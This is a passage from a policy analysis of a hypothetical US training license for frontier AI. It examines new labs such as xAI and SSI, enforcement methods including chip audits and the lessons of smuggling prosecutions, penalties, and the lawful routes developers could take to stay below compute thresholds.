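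## 2023–2026: New frontier developers, and what a license would have changed

Congress never enacted a training license, so companies that set out to build frontier AI after 2023 faced only the usual obstacles of raising money, getting equipment and hiring people. Rosenberg and Kotite, partners at the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, count more than $40 billion raised since 2024 by new researcher-led AI labs. They invest in such labs and have a reason to promote them, but several of these companies have each raised billions of dollars.

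### The record since 2023

Few of the new developers have achieved much yet. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, counts a released model as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognized index. By that standard, xAI is the only one of the main American entrants since 2023 to have released a frontier model. Elon Musk started xAI with researchers from several leading labs, and it is now part of SpaceX.

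| Company | Founded | Founders' earlier employers | Money raised | Largest known training run | Time to a competitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others | About $12 billion by the end of 2024 | About 5 × 10^26 operations, above both 10^25 and 10^26 | 23 months |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | Google DeepMind | About $4.6 billion | Unknown, probably below 10^25 | None yet; first large model after 31 months |
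| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | June 2024 | OpenAI | About $8 billion | Unknown | Nothing released |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | OpenAI | Over $2 billion | About 1.1 × 10^25, above 10^25 only | None yet; first model after 17 months |
| Mirendil | Launched June 2026 | Google DeepMind | $1.2 billion | Unknown | None yet |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Google | $1.2 billion | Unknown | None yet |

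Some of the funding totals rest on press reports. Nvidia's investment makes up most of SSI's $8 billion, but the two companies did not give an amount when they announced the deal. The $5 billion figure comes from Bloomberg, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026). For Reflection, FutureSearch found $2.13 billion firmly confirmed and another $2.5 billion only reported. Rojas (2026) reports Mirendil's two rounds in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*. The news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page cites the Financial Times for the sum raised by Discovery Loop, whose founder, Jeff Dean, was Google's chief scientist.

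The compute figures are estimates too. Epoch AI puts Grok 2, an early xAI model, at 3.0 × 10^25 operations and Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, based on training time, hardware and company statements. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. According to Latent Space (2026), it has 41 billion active weights and trained on 45 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Reflection's Beam has 23.4 billion active weights, according to Turing Post (2026). It would have needed 71 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach 10^25 operations, far more than Inkling's 45 trillion, though reinforcement learning could have added to its total compute.

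Both models are well behind the leaders. In October 2026, Inkling scored 25 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the top five models scored between 54 and 58, according to FutureSearch. Beam scored 30. A license triggered at 10^25 operations would have covered Inkling but might have missed Beam, which is slightly better. Thinking Machines could also have avoided the license by training Inkling on about 10 percent fewer tokens, if only pretraining counted toward the threshold.

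Cheaper efforts would have fallen well below the licensing thresholds. Arcee, a San Francisco company, trained a model with 13 billion active weights on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). That is about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. VentureBeat reports that the 33-day run cost $20 million, nearly half the money Arcee had raised. A large company can also stay below the thresholds. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, and the figures in Towards AI's *TAI #208* imply about 7 × 10^24 operations. Microsoft could afford a far larger run, so its next model might need a license.

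### xAI under a license

xAI released Grok 2 in August 2024, Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July 2025. Suppose xAI had needed a license for each covered training run, that the agency approved every application, and that xAI applied only when it was otherwise ready to train. Suppose also that Grok 4, for which xAI relied heavily on reinforcement learning, counted as a new run. The releases would have moved as follows:

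| Model | Actual release | 10^26 trigger, 90-day review | 10^26 trigger, one-year review | 10^25 trigger, 90-day review | 10^25 trigger, one-year review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2024 | August 2024 | November 2024 | August 2025 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | May 2025 | February 2026 | August 2025 | February 2027 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | January 2026 | July 2027 | April 2026 | July 2028 |

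The delays accumulate because each model waits for its own review and every review before it. With a licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP and one-year reviews, Grok 3 would still be unreleased.

A delay sets a developer back further when its competitors are moving faster. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows by half in 90 days, so releasing Grok 3 three months late would have been like releasing a model trained with 3.1 × 10^26 operations on time. That is still about twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025. A one-year delay would have been like releasing a model of 9 × 10^25 operations, which would have put xAI among its competitors instead of ahead of them. Two one-year delays would have been like releasing a model of 1.8 × 10^25 operations, less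 than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

Grok 3 was the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data, so if training above that threshold had required a license, many of xAI's competitors could have kept training while xAI waited for one. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released the same month, used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but that figure is imprecise, and several other leading models have no estimate. If the estimates are roughly right, xAI crossed the threshold before its larger rivals because it was using scale to make up for a late start.

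xAI could have avoided some of the delay by applying early. It says it built Colossus, its data center in Memphis, in 122 days. A 90-day review that began with construction would have ended before the chips were ready and cost xAI no time at all. A one-year review would still have held up training by seven or eight months. But an early application requires a settled plan, and a company that is still hiring its first researchers may not have one.

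Waiting also costs money if the chips sit idle. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 chips cost $432 million over 90 days and about $1.75 billion over a year. xAI owned its chips and could have used them for smaller models while it waited, and it could now also rent them out. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a newer SpaceX data center, Colossus II, supplies Anthropic under agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

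The same review would inconvenience the landlord but might put Reflection, its tenant, out of business. Reflection rents chips at Colossus II for roughly $150 million a month, according to FutureSearch, so a year of waiting for a license would cost it $1.8 billion, or 39 percent of the money it has reportedly raised. Either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice, so Reflection could stop paying fairly soon, but it might not get the chips back when its license arrived.

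Companies also cause themselves delays much longer than a single 90-day review. Musk planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but it was still unreleased in early December. In the meantime, his engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the software that trains and runs the models.

Reviews would matter more if they applied to every update. SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*) and Grok 4.6 about five weeks later (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*). If each had counted as a covered run, the review would have lasted more than twice as long as the gap between the two releases.

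A short delay can hurt a weaker company more than a stronger one. Thinking Machines' Inkling, for example, was the highest-scoring American model with published weights when it came out in mid-July. With a trigger of 10^25, a 90-day review would have moved its release to mid-October, within days of the release of Beam, which scored higher. Thinking Machines would have lost its three months in first place, when a new company's model gets most of its attention.

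### The barriers that already exist

A barrier is binding if removing it would let a company enter. A license requirement is not binding for most would-be entrants, because without it they would still lack the other things they need to enter.

**Capital** is the first obstacle for a company like Arcee, which would have to raise many times its total funding to reach 10^26 operations. It is much less of a problem for famous researchers. Rosenberg and Kotite note that SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its announcement, and that investors valued it at $32 billion less than a year later although it had no public roadmap. Even so, FutureSearch expects that by the end of 2028 the best-funded of the new labs will have raised only about a tenth of what OpenAI raised in its latest round.

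**Chips** are harder to get than money. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) calls compute the scarce resource in the AI race, and Nvidia strongly influences who gets it. Nvidia invested $800 million in Reflection, which rents Nvidia chips that SpaceX bought. It also invested in Thinking Machines, which is to receive at least a gigawatt of its next-generation systems, according to NVIDIA. SSI's deal will increase its compute about tenfold (NVIDIA, 2026). In effect, three of the six companies in the table got access to chips through one supplier, which could choose its customers without publishing criteria or hearing appeals. Entrants already face something like a may-issue license, except that Nvidia profits from admitting them.

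**Memory and electricity** mostly come with the data center a new developer rents, so a shortage means higher rent or a later start date. A company that builds its own data center has to deal with shortages directly. In Memphis, xAI brought in gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power quickly. xAI could solve that problem by spending more, but spending would not shorten a review of fixed length.

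**Senior staff** are scarce. FutureSearch expects hiring from the leading labs to be slowed by garden leave, in which a company pays departing employees not to join competitors for a time. At SSI, it could confirm from public information only two former senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, both founders. But a lab can attract money without being large, as SSI has with about 50 employees. Reflection has grown from roughly 60 employees to 230 in a year.

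**Data** looks like the lowest of these barriers, at least for reaching the middle of the field. Thinking Machines assembled 45 trillion tokens within about a year of its founding. It also used material generated by other companies' open models, including one from the Chinese lab Moonshot, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Microsoft (2026) pretrained its model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written public and licensed text. Records of how millions of customers use a model are harder for a newcomer to get, and may be worth more.

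Companies can face several of these barriers while a license review is under way. Thinking Machines expects its new chips in early 2027. If it had applied for a license in mid-2026, a 90-day review would have ended before the chips were due, but a one-year review would have kept it waiting until mid-2027, after they were due. The length of the review therefore matters most to companies that have already overcome the other barriers. SSI is probably the closest to having done so, because it has money and a chip deal.

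Some entrants hope to train AI with less data and compute. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, describes one that was founded in late 2025 and raised $1 billion to do so. If it succeeds, it might lower the capital and chip barriers and stay below a compute threshold for licensing.

### Whether a license would frighten investors

A licensing requirement could stop a company before it applies, if investors refuse to fund it. There is little direct evidence on this. Investors put billions into new labs while senators were proposing licenses, but no proposal was close to becoming law, so that investment is weak evidence of how they would react to an actual requirement. There is a hint in FutureSearch's forecast of Reflection's first major release, which counted an exemption for American open models from government security reviews as a factor in the release's favor.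 FutureSearch said it would otherwise have factored in the reviews as an obstacle.

Delay alone probably would not deter the investors who back these companies. SSI has gone more than two years without releasing anything, and its value has risen. The risk of refusal is more likely to deter them. If a fund puts $1 billion into an entrant with a 10 percent chance of returning $20 billion, the expected return is $2 billion. A one-year delay, discounted at 25 percent, lowers it to $1.6 billion. A 50 percent chance of refusal lowers it to $1 billion, which leaves no expected profit.

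The fund could protect itself by holding back most of the money until the agency decides. If it risked only $100 million on the application, it would have an even chance of making an expected $1 billion or losing $100 million, for an expected profit of $450 million. A training license therefore deters investors less than a deployment license with the same odds. But holding money back only works if the researchers will wait too, and those with offers from several labs may not join one that is not yet allowed to train a large model.

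### Who would found a rival after a merger

The founders in the table all came from established labs or hired heavily from them. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind merged, many more people with that experience would become available at once. Some would object to working for the government or under its secrecy rules, some would fail the vetting, and others would want to run their own company.

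A new developer would not need many people. Suppose the merged labs employed 5,000 researchers and engineers, and 5 percent declined to join the merger. That would be 250 people, more than Reflection employs and five times as many as SSI employs. Most of them would live in California, where the law voids most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Garden leave might delay them by some months.

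Some senior researchers turn down well-funded projects to start their own. AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026) describes two who were candidates to lead Project Prometheus, an AI company backed by Jeff Bezos. They founded Accelerated Understanding instead and unveiled a model in August 2026. But Prometheus was one private employer among many, and refusing a national program might feel different.

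A license would be a bigger obstacle for these people than it would have been for xAI. Experienced colleagues would be available and investors would have fewer competitors to worry about, so staff and capital would be easier to get just when the government had the most reason to add another barrier.

### Too few to matter, or few enough to stop

The record supports two different conclusions. The first is that entry is already so hard that a license would add little difficulty. Only one of these companies has reached the frontier in almost four years, and its founder was among the richest people in the world. FutureSearch's median forecasts have SSI reaching the frontier in April 2031, Reflection in October 2031 and Thinking Machines in January 2032. Its range for SSI runs from November 2027 to July 2039, so even a one-year review would be small compared with the uncertainty. The forecasts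 are speculative, but they are consistent with the test scores.

One argument that a license would block new developers is that there are so few of them. A regulator could have identified the serious entrants from press releases, since even SSI, the most secretive, announced its chip deal. A rough estimate from the size of the run and the number of chips puts the start of Grok 3's training in August 2024, about 17 months after xAI was founded. During that time, officials could have seen the company hire researchers, raise money and fill a building in Memphis with chips.

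The second reading is stronger for a government that wants to protect its own program, because the threat to such a program comes mainly from the exceptional entrant rather than the typical one. FutureSearch's range implies roughly a one-in-ten chance that SSI will have a frontier model by November 2027. A one-year review starting in December 2026 would run past that date, and training could not begin until the review ended.

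An honest 90-day review would have delayed Grok 3 from February to May 2025, but it would not have kept xAI out. The model would probably still have had the largest known training run in the world. To stop a company like xAI, the government would have had to refuse the license or take a year or more over each application, and xAI had the money to challenge either in court.

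## 2024–2026: How a training license would be enforced

A law-abiding company stops when the government refuses it a license. To stop any other company, the government has to detect the training run, order the company to end it and enforce the order. No federal agency has had to enforce a license for AI training. The closest evidence comes from the Commerce and Justice Departments' efforts to stop smugglers from taking Nvidia chips to China.

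### Application and inspection

Enforcement would start with the developer's paperwork. Belfield suggests that a developer argue in writing that its planned run is acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, the company's security and its plans for testing. If the developer also had to report the location of the chips and the dates of the run, inspectors would know where to go and what they should find there.

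The agency would need time just to produce the form. Mark and Scher describe the usual steps for a major federal rule: a White House review of up to 90 days, public comment for 30 to 180 days, and a second White House review of up to 90 days. These steps take seven months to a year, not counting the time to draft the rule or answer the comments. They estimate that getting permission to collect the same information from ten or more companies can take another 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this process. Without such an exemption, a ban on unlicensed training that took effect immediately would hold up every newcomer until the agency was ready to accept applications, while established developers kept selling their existing models.

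Belfield proposes that the largest data centers give auditors detailed but anonymized reports of how they use their chips, and that inspectors later check the reports on site. In one scheme he describes, the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to solve it in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing, but a licensing agency would only need to know how many chips a company has working together, and for how long.

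S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025, would provide for much less enforcement. It gives inspectors no power to enter a data center.

### Who could notice an unlicensed run

A developer without a license would file nothing, so the agency would have to rely on other people.

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider knows who is paying and how many chips are running. In January 2024, the Commerce Department's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, issued by its Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to file a report whenever they had "knowledge" that a foreign customer's business could result in training a large model suited to malicious hacking. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce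 Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by refusing to look.

The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed but not enacted. By then, Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it, Biden's order on AI. Even if enacted, the rule would not have covered American start-ups, because it applied only to foreign customers. A licensing law would have to extend the same checks to Americans, and the checks would still not cover a company like xAI that owns its chips.

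Chip sellers could fill part of that gap, since Nvidia knows who has ordered enough hardware for a frontier run. But a seller may know only the first buyer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to others in Southeast Asia. According to Dent's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (2026), American officials have also reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on customers. Nvidia might also be reluctant to report its customers, because it has invested in several of the start-ups involved.

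A large cluster's electricity use is hard to hide. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 20,000 of them draw 28 megawatts, about as much as 23,000 American homes. A utility would know about a customer of that size months in advance, but it would not know whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions. Inspectors could therefore use power records to decide which buildings to visit, but not to prove a violation.

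Employees know what the chips are doing. Suppose each employee independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting an illegal run. At a company with 50 employees, about the size of SSI, the chance that at least one reports it is 64 percent. At a company with 230, about the size of Reflection, it is 99 percent. Real employees' decisions are not independent, since they share beliefs and often own stock, but it is still hard for a large company to keep a frontier run secret. S. 2938 contains no reward or protection for whistleblowers, and adding them would improve the bill at little expense.

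The developer may also reveal the run when it raises money. Start-ups that raise money privately usually have to file a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and they have to tell investors what the money is for.

### What chip smuggling shows about detection

The largest smuggling case involves servers made by Super Micro, a California company. According to the indictment, summarized in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China in unmarked boxes in a few weeks of spring 2025 alone.

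*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes several checks that failed. Super Micro's compliance team held up shipments and began audits, but two insiders allegedly got the holds lifted, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-center space. The conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers for an audit in August 2025, then reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December after moving serial-number stickers with a hair dryer.

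One of the three defendants, a contractor, has pleaded guilty. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates the start of the scheme to about October 2023. Prosecutors brought charges 29 months later, in March 2026, which is enough time for six 145-day training runs, each using 10^26 operations on 20,000 H100s. Officials must have become suspicious before they brought charges, but even the December 2025 inspection came 26 months after the scheme began.

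The other cases involve simpler disguises. Prosecutors say that a Tampa company with a real estate name exported 400 Nvidia chips, and that a Texas shell company labeled its shipments "adapter modules". The owner of a California firm faces charges over more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) counts eleven people charged in four cases since November 2025, over about $974 million in chips and servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) adds a fifth prosecution and mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers. If each server held eight H100s, as is typical, together they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under six months.

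These prosecutions show that officials who rely on documents and a count of boxes can overlook enough hardware for a frontier run. Either the cryptographic puzzles that Belfield describes or an electricity meter would have exposed the dummy servers immediately. Nobody knows how much smuggling the government missed, so the prosecutions can't be used to estimate the share it detects.

Still, an unlicensed training run inside the United States should be much easier to find than a smuggled server. The run would stay in one place for weeks or months, use a great deal of power and need staff whom the FBI could interview. Smugglers can move servers through Southeast Asia, where a single American export control officer covers the whole region as well as Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*.

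### Ordering a run to stop

An agency that finds an unlicensed run needs the power to stop it. Belfield would halt frontier runs that break the rules and let the government punish both the developer and the data center operator according to their share of the blame. An operator facing that risk would probably ask to see a license before renting out 20,000 chips. To stop a developer that owns its data center, the agency would need an injunction, a court order that a judge can enforce with fines or jail for contempt. S. 2938 does not provide for one.

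Delay would still favor the developer. If the agency noticed a 145-day run on day 60 and needed another 30 days to get an injunction, the developer would already have done 62 percent of the training. The injunction would also have to cover the partly trained weights, or the developer could finish training elsewhere.

Open disputes may be a bigger problem than secret training runs. A well-funded company could claim that its run was just below the licensing threshold, or that reinforcement learning did not count toward the total, and keep training while its lawyers argued. A temporary order could stop the run within days, while a fine would come only after the dispute ended.

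The Constitution also limits what such orders can do. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that people write to train a model, but not the model's weights, because these are instructions to a machine and no one uses them to communicate ideas. Courts have not settled the question. If a court found that a license restricted speech, it would treat the license as an administrative prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Such a license generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. A licensing system based on neutral safety tests could meet those requirements, but one that let officials refuse a qualified company to protect a government program would have trouble meeting at least the requirements for clear standards and justified refusals.

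### What the penalties would deter

Congress could choose from several penalties for training without a license, most of which already exist elsewhere in federal law.

| Penalty | Where it comes from | Effect on a well-funded entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Daily fine | S. 2938, at least $1 million a day | Small compared with the value of a frontier model |
| Court order | Many federal statutes | Stops the run or the release |
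| Loss of access to chips | Belfield's proposal | Prevents the next run, but not one on chips it already owns |
| Deletion of the model | Federal Trade Commission settlements over misused data | Removes the benefit, unless copies have spread |
| Ban on individuals | Securities law, which lets courts bar people from running public companies | Severe for a start-up built around a few famous researchers |
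| Prison | Export law, up to 20 years | Frightens the people whose help the company needs |

The Sanders–Casar bill of 2026 also includes criminal penalties.

A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which is about 1.1 percent of SSI's $32 billion valuation in 2025 and about 6 percent of the valuation of Flapping Airplanes, a much younger company. But a start-up pays fines from its cash, and $365 million is about 18 percent of the $2 billion that Thinking Machines raised in 2025. The bill sets no maximum, so a court might impose more.

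A daily fine also burdens the richest developers least, because they can use more chips and finish a run sooner. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. On 20,000 H100s it takes 145 days, and fines at the minimum rate would roughly double the cost. On 100,000 H100s it takes 29 days, and the fines would add about 21 percent.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose a start-up worth $32 billion thinks a frontier model would make it worth 10 percent more, a gain of $3.2 billion. If the government has a 50 percent chance of detecting the run and would impose the minimum daily fine for a full year, the expected penalty is about $183 million. After paying for the run, the company would still expect to gain almost $2.9 billion. To remove that profit, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion, nearly 17 years of daily fines at the minimum rate.

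If the government instead ordered the company to stop the run before the model was useful, with the same chance of detection, the company would lose half of its expected gain, or $1.6 billion. That is almost nine times the expected fine. The company would still expect a profit. With the order alone, it would expect a loss only if the government had about a 96 percent chance of detecting the run in time.

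A ban on releasing an unlicensed model could come close to that, because a company can't sell a frontier model to the public without the government finding out. It would do less about a company that used the model only in-house, and nothing about copies that were already online. The calculation also assumes that investors would pay full price for a company with an illegal model, which they probably would not. The threat of losing investors might deter most start-ups more than any of the penalties in the table.

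Penalties also lose force when they come late. In November 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted the Chinese technology company Huawei of fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, in a case that had been famous since 2018. Huawei had meanwhile expanded into AI chips, and it plans to appeal (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). Sentencing will not happen until September 2027 (Morales, 2026, *Huawei convicted of money laundering, conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and fraud*). At a discount rate of 25 percent a year, a $365 million fine paid nine years from now costs a company about $49 million in present value.

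Huawei is harder to prosecute than a San Francisco start-up would be because it is a foreign company. It also survived chip restrictions by developing its own chips, which is a reason for caution about relying on such restrictions. An American start-up could not easily develop its own chips, so losing access to Nvidia's would hurt it far more.

### Who would run the system

The caseload might be small. Belfield expects only a few companies to be able to do frontier training runs, each once or twice a year. If ten companies applied twice a year, a staff of a hundred could give each of the 20 applications serious attention, but it would be harder to find people qualified to judge them.

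The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, is the government's main source of expertise on them. IFP, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. Reflection, which has yet to build a frontier model, pays about that much every three days to rent chips. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year.

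The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses chip exports, has more experience with enforcement. GAO, Congress's auditing office, found that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in 2024 but had no long-term workforce plan. For 2027, BIS has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 additional enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Covering costs through fines is a questionable goal for a licensing agency, because stopping a dangerous run early would do more good than fining the company afterwards.

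BIS's average speed in processing licenses also fell between the start of 2025 and mid-2026, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) also attributes the slowdown to a lack of policy direction. The delays held up exports that President Trump wanted to increase, so an agency can keep companies waiting without intending to exclude them.

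A company could sue if the agency refused it a license. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision that Mark and Scher discuss, a court can overturn an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider or gave reasons that contradict the evidence. Since 2024, courts have also had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency. Both rules would help an entrant whose application failed for unstated reasons. But a court that rules against an agency usually sends the application back for a new decision, so the company could win and still have to wait.

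CAISI's independence is already in doubt, even without a government AI program. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that when the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, CAISI's tests seemed to have little influence, and that people close to the President fought over the outcome. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its test results. If the results are secret, a rejected company will struggle to prove that the agency ignored them.

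A government program would make this worse, partly because experts are scarce. Most of the people best able to judge a frontier run would work for the program, and a small licensing agency would be tempted to borrow them. They would then read a competitor's plans and advise on whether to approve them. Congress could forbid such loans and pay for outside reviewers, such as academics or the UK AI Security Institute. It could also make approval automatic if the agency missed its deadline. That would protect entrants from deliberate delay but would also let a dangerous run go ahead whenever the agency was short of staff.

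## 2024–2026: How developers could avoid a license

Developers could lawfully avoid a license or unlawfully evade one, a distinction borrowed from tax law. Training a cheaper model below the threshold would be avoidance, while training a larger one and lying about its size would be evasion. Some other routes could be either, depending on how Congress wrote the law. No American company has yet needed a training license, so the evidence comes from what developers have done for other reasons, such as saving money or getting around export controls.

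### Training below the threshold

The simplest route is to wait until training gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in math, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. The cost fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by 66 percent a quarter, and the decline slowed to 32 percent a quarter two years later.

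These figures measure the cost of answering questions with a finished model, not the compute needed to train it. A developer can lower the cost per answer by training a small model for longer, but this raises training compute. Prices also fall when companies accept smaller profits.

If the training compute needed for a given capability did fall 13-fold a year, though, a capability that takes 10^27 operations today would drop below the usual threshold of 10^26 in about 11 months. Estimates of how fast training compute itself falls vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that put the yearly fall at about three- to fourfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares models from 2023 to 2025 with the later models that matched them using the least training compute, and estimates a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall. It forecast a 20-fold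 fall for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Time for a 10^27 capability to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of the forecast) | 40 months |
| 3-fold (lower estimates) | 25 months |
| 13-fold (if training followed cost per answer) | 11 months |
| 20-fold (central forecast) | 9 months |
| 200-fold (high end of the forecast) | 5 months |

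The higher estimates, which include training after pretraining and whatever developers learned from stronger models, are uncertain. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the yearly rate for individual score levels ranges from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, and a critic objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests. But the critic agreed that threefold was too low for a developer that is catching up. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 4 percent of 10^26, and no other model in the data reached its score with fewer.

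This route is lawful and fairly cheap, since a run just below 10^26 operations costs $120 million to $140 million at the rental prices assumed earlier. But the resulting models would be about 11 months behind the best ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best models gain about 14 points a year on its capabilities index, so that lag amounts to about 13 points. The lag would grow if the leaders kept using more compute. If their largest runs went from 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 operations in a year, a developer limited to 10^26 would go from 11 months behind to 18, even with a 13-fold yearly gain in efficiency. A fixed threshold therefore holds back an entrant quite well while the government program keeps scaling up, but much less well if the program pauses.

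A badly written threshold would give developers more room to avoid a license. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on the same index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raises a similar problem with voluntary limits based on how well a model predicts text, since that measure leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. A licensing threshold that counted only pretraining compute would have the same gap. Congress could close it by counting all training together, as the House's FRONTIER Act does.

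To catch efficient models as well, the government could lower the threshold or add a capability test, with the drawbacks already described.

### Starting from another company's model

An entrant can skip most of the training by adapting a model whose weights someone else has published. The best of these are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, the top American open-weight model, 177 days behind. The lag is longer for hacking and related tasks, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing in 2024.

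A model a few months behind the frontier is good enough for many customers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. They also report that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

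Adapting an existing model might cost a few million dollars, and it would be lawful without a license unless the requirement covered derived models. An entrant that does this competes more for customers than for the technical lead, because most of its model's ability comes from a company it does not control. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, the American companies that adapt them would have to start training their own models.

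Congress could count the original developer's compute toward the adapted model's total. But foreign developers may not disclose how much compute they used, and the rule would require any small company that made minor changes to Kimi to get a license. Applying the rule only above a minimum amount of added training would exempt most of these companies. The government still could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimated that the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

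A developer can also train its model on the answers of another model whose weights are secret. This is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange produced 4,000 tokens at $25 per million, the answers would have cost only $1.6 million.

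The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) states that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that such campaigns significantly reduce the time and money needed to train a frontier model. The think tank SCSP's report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* puts Fable 5 at 163 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K3 at 158. At 14 points a year, that gap is about four months of progress. But SCSP cautions that test scores cannot be used to separate what Chinese companies copied from what they achieved through their own engineering.

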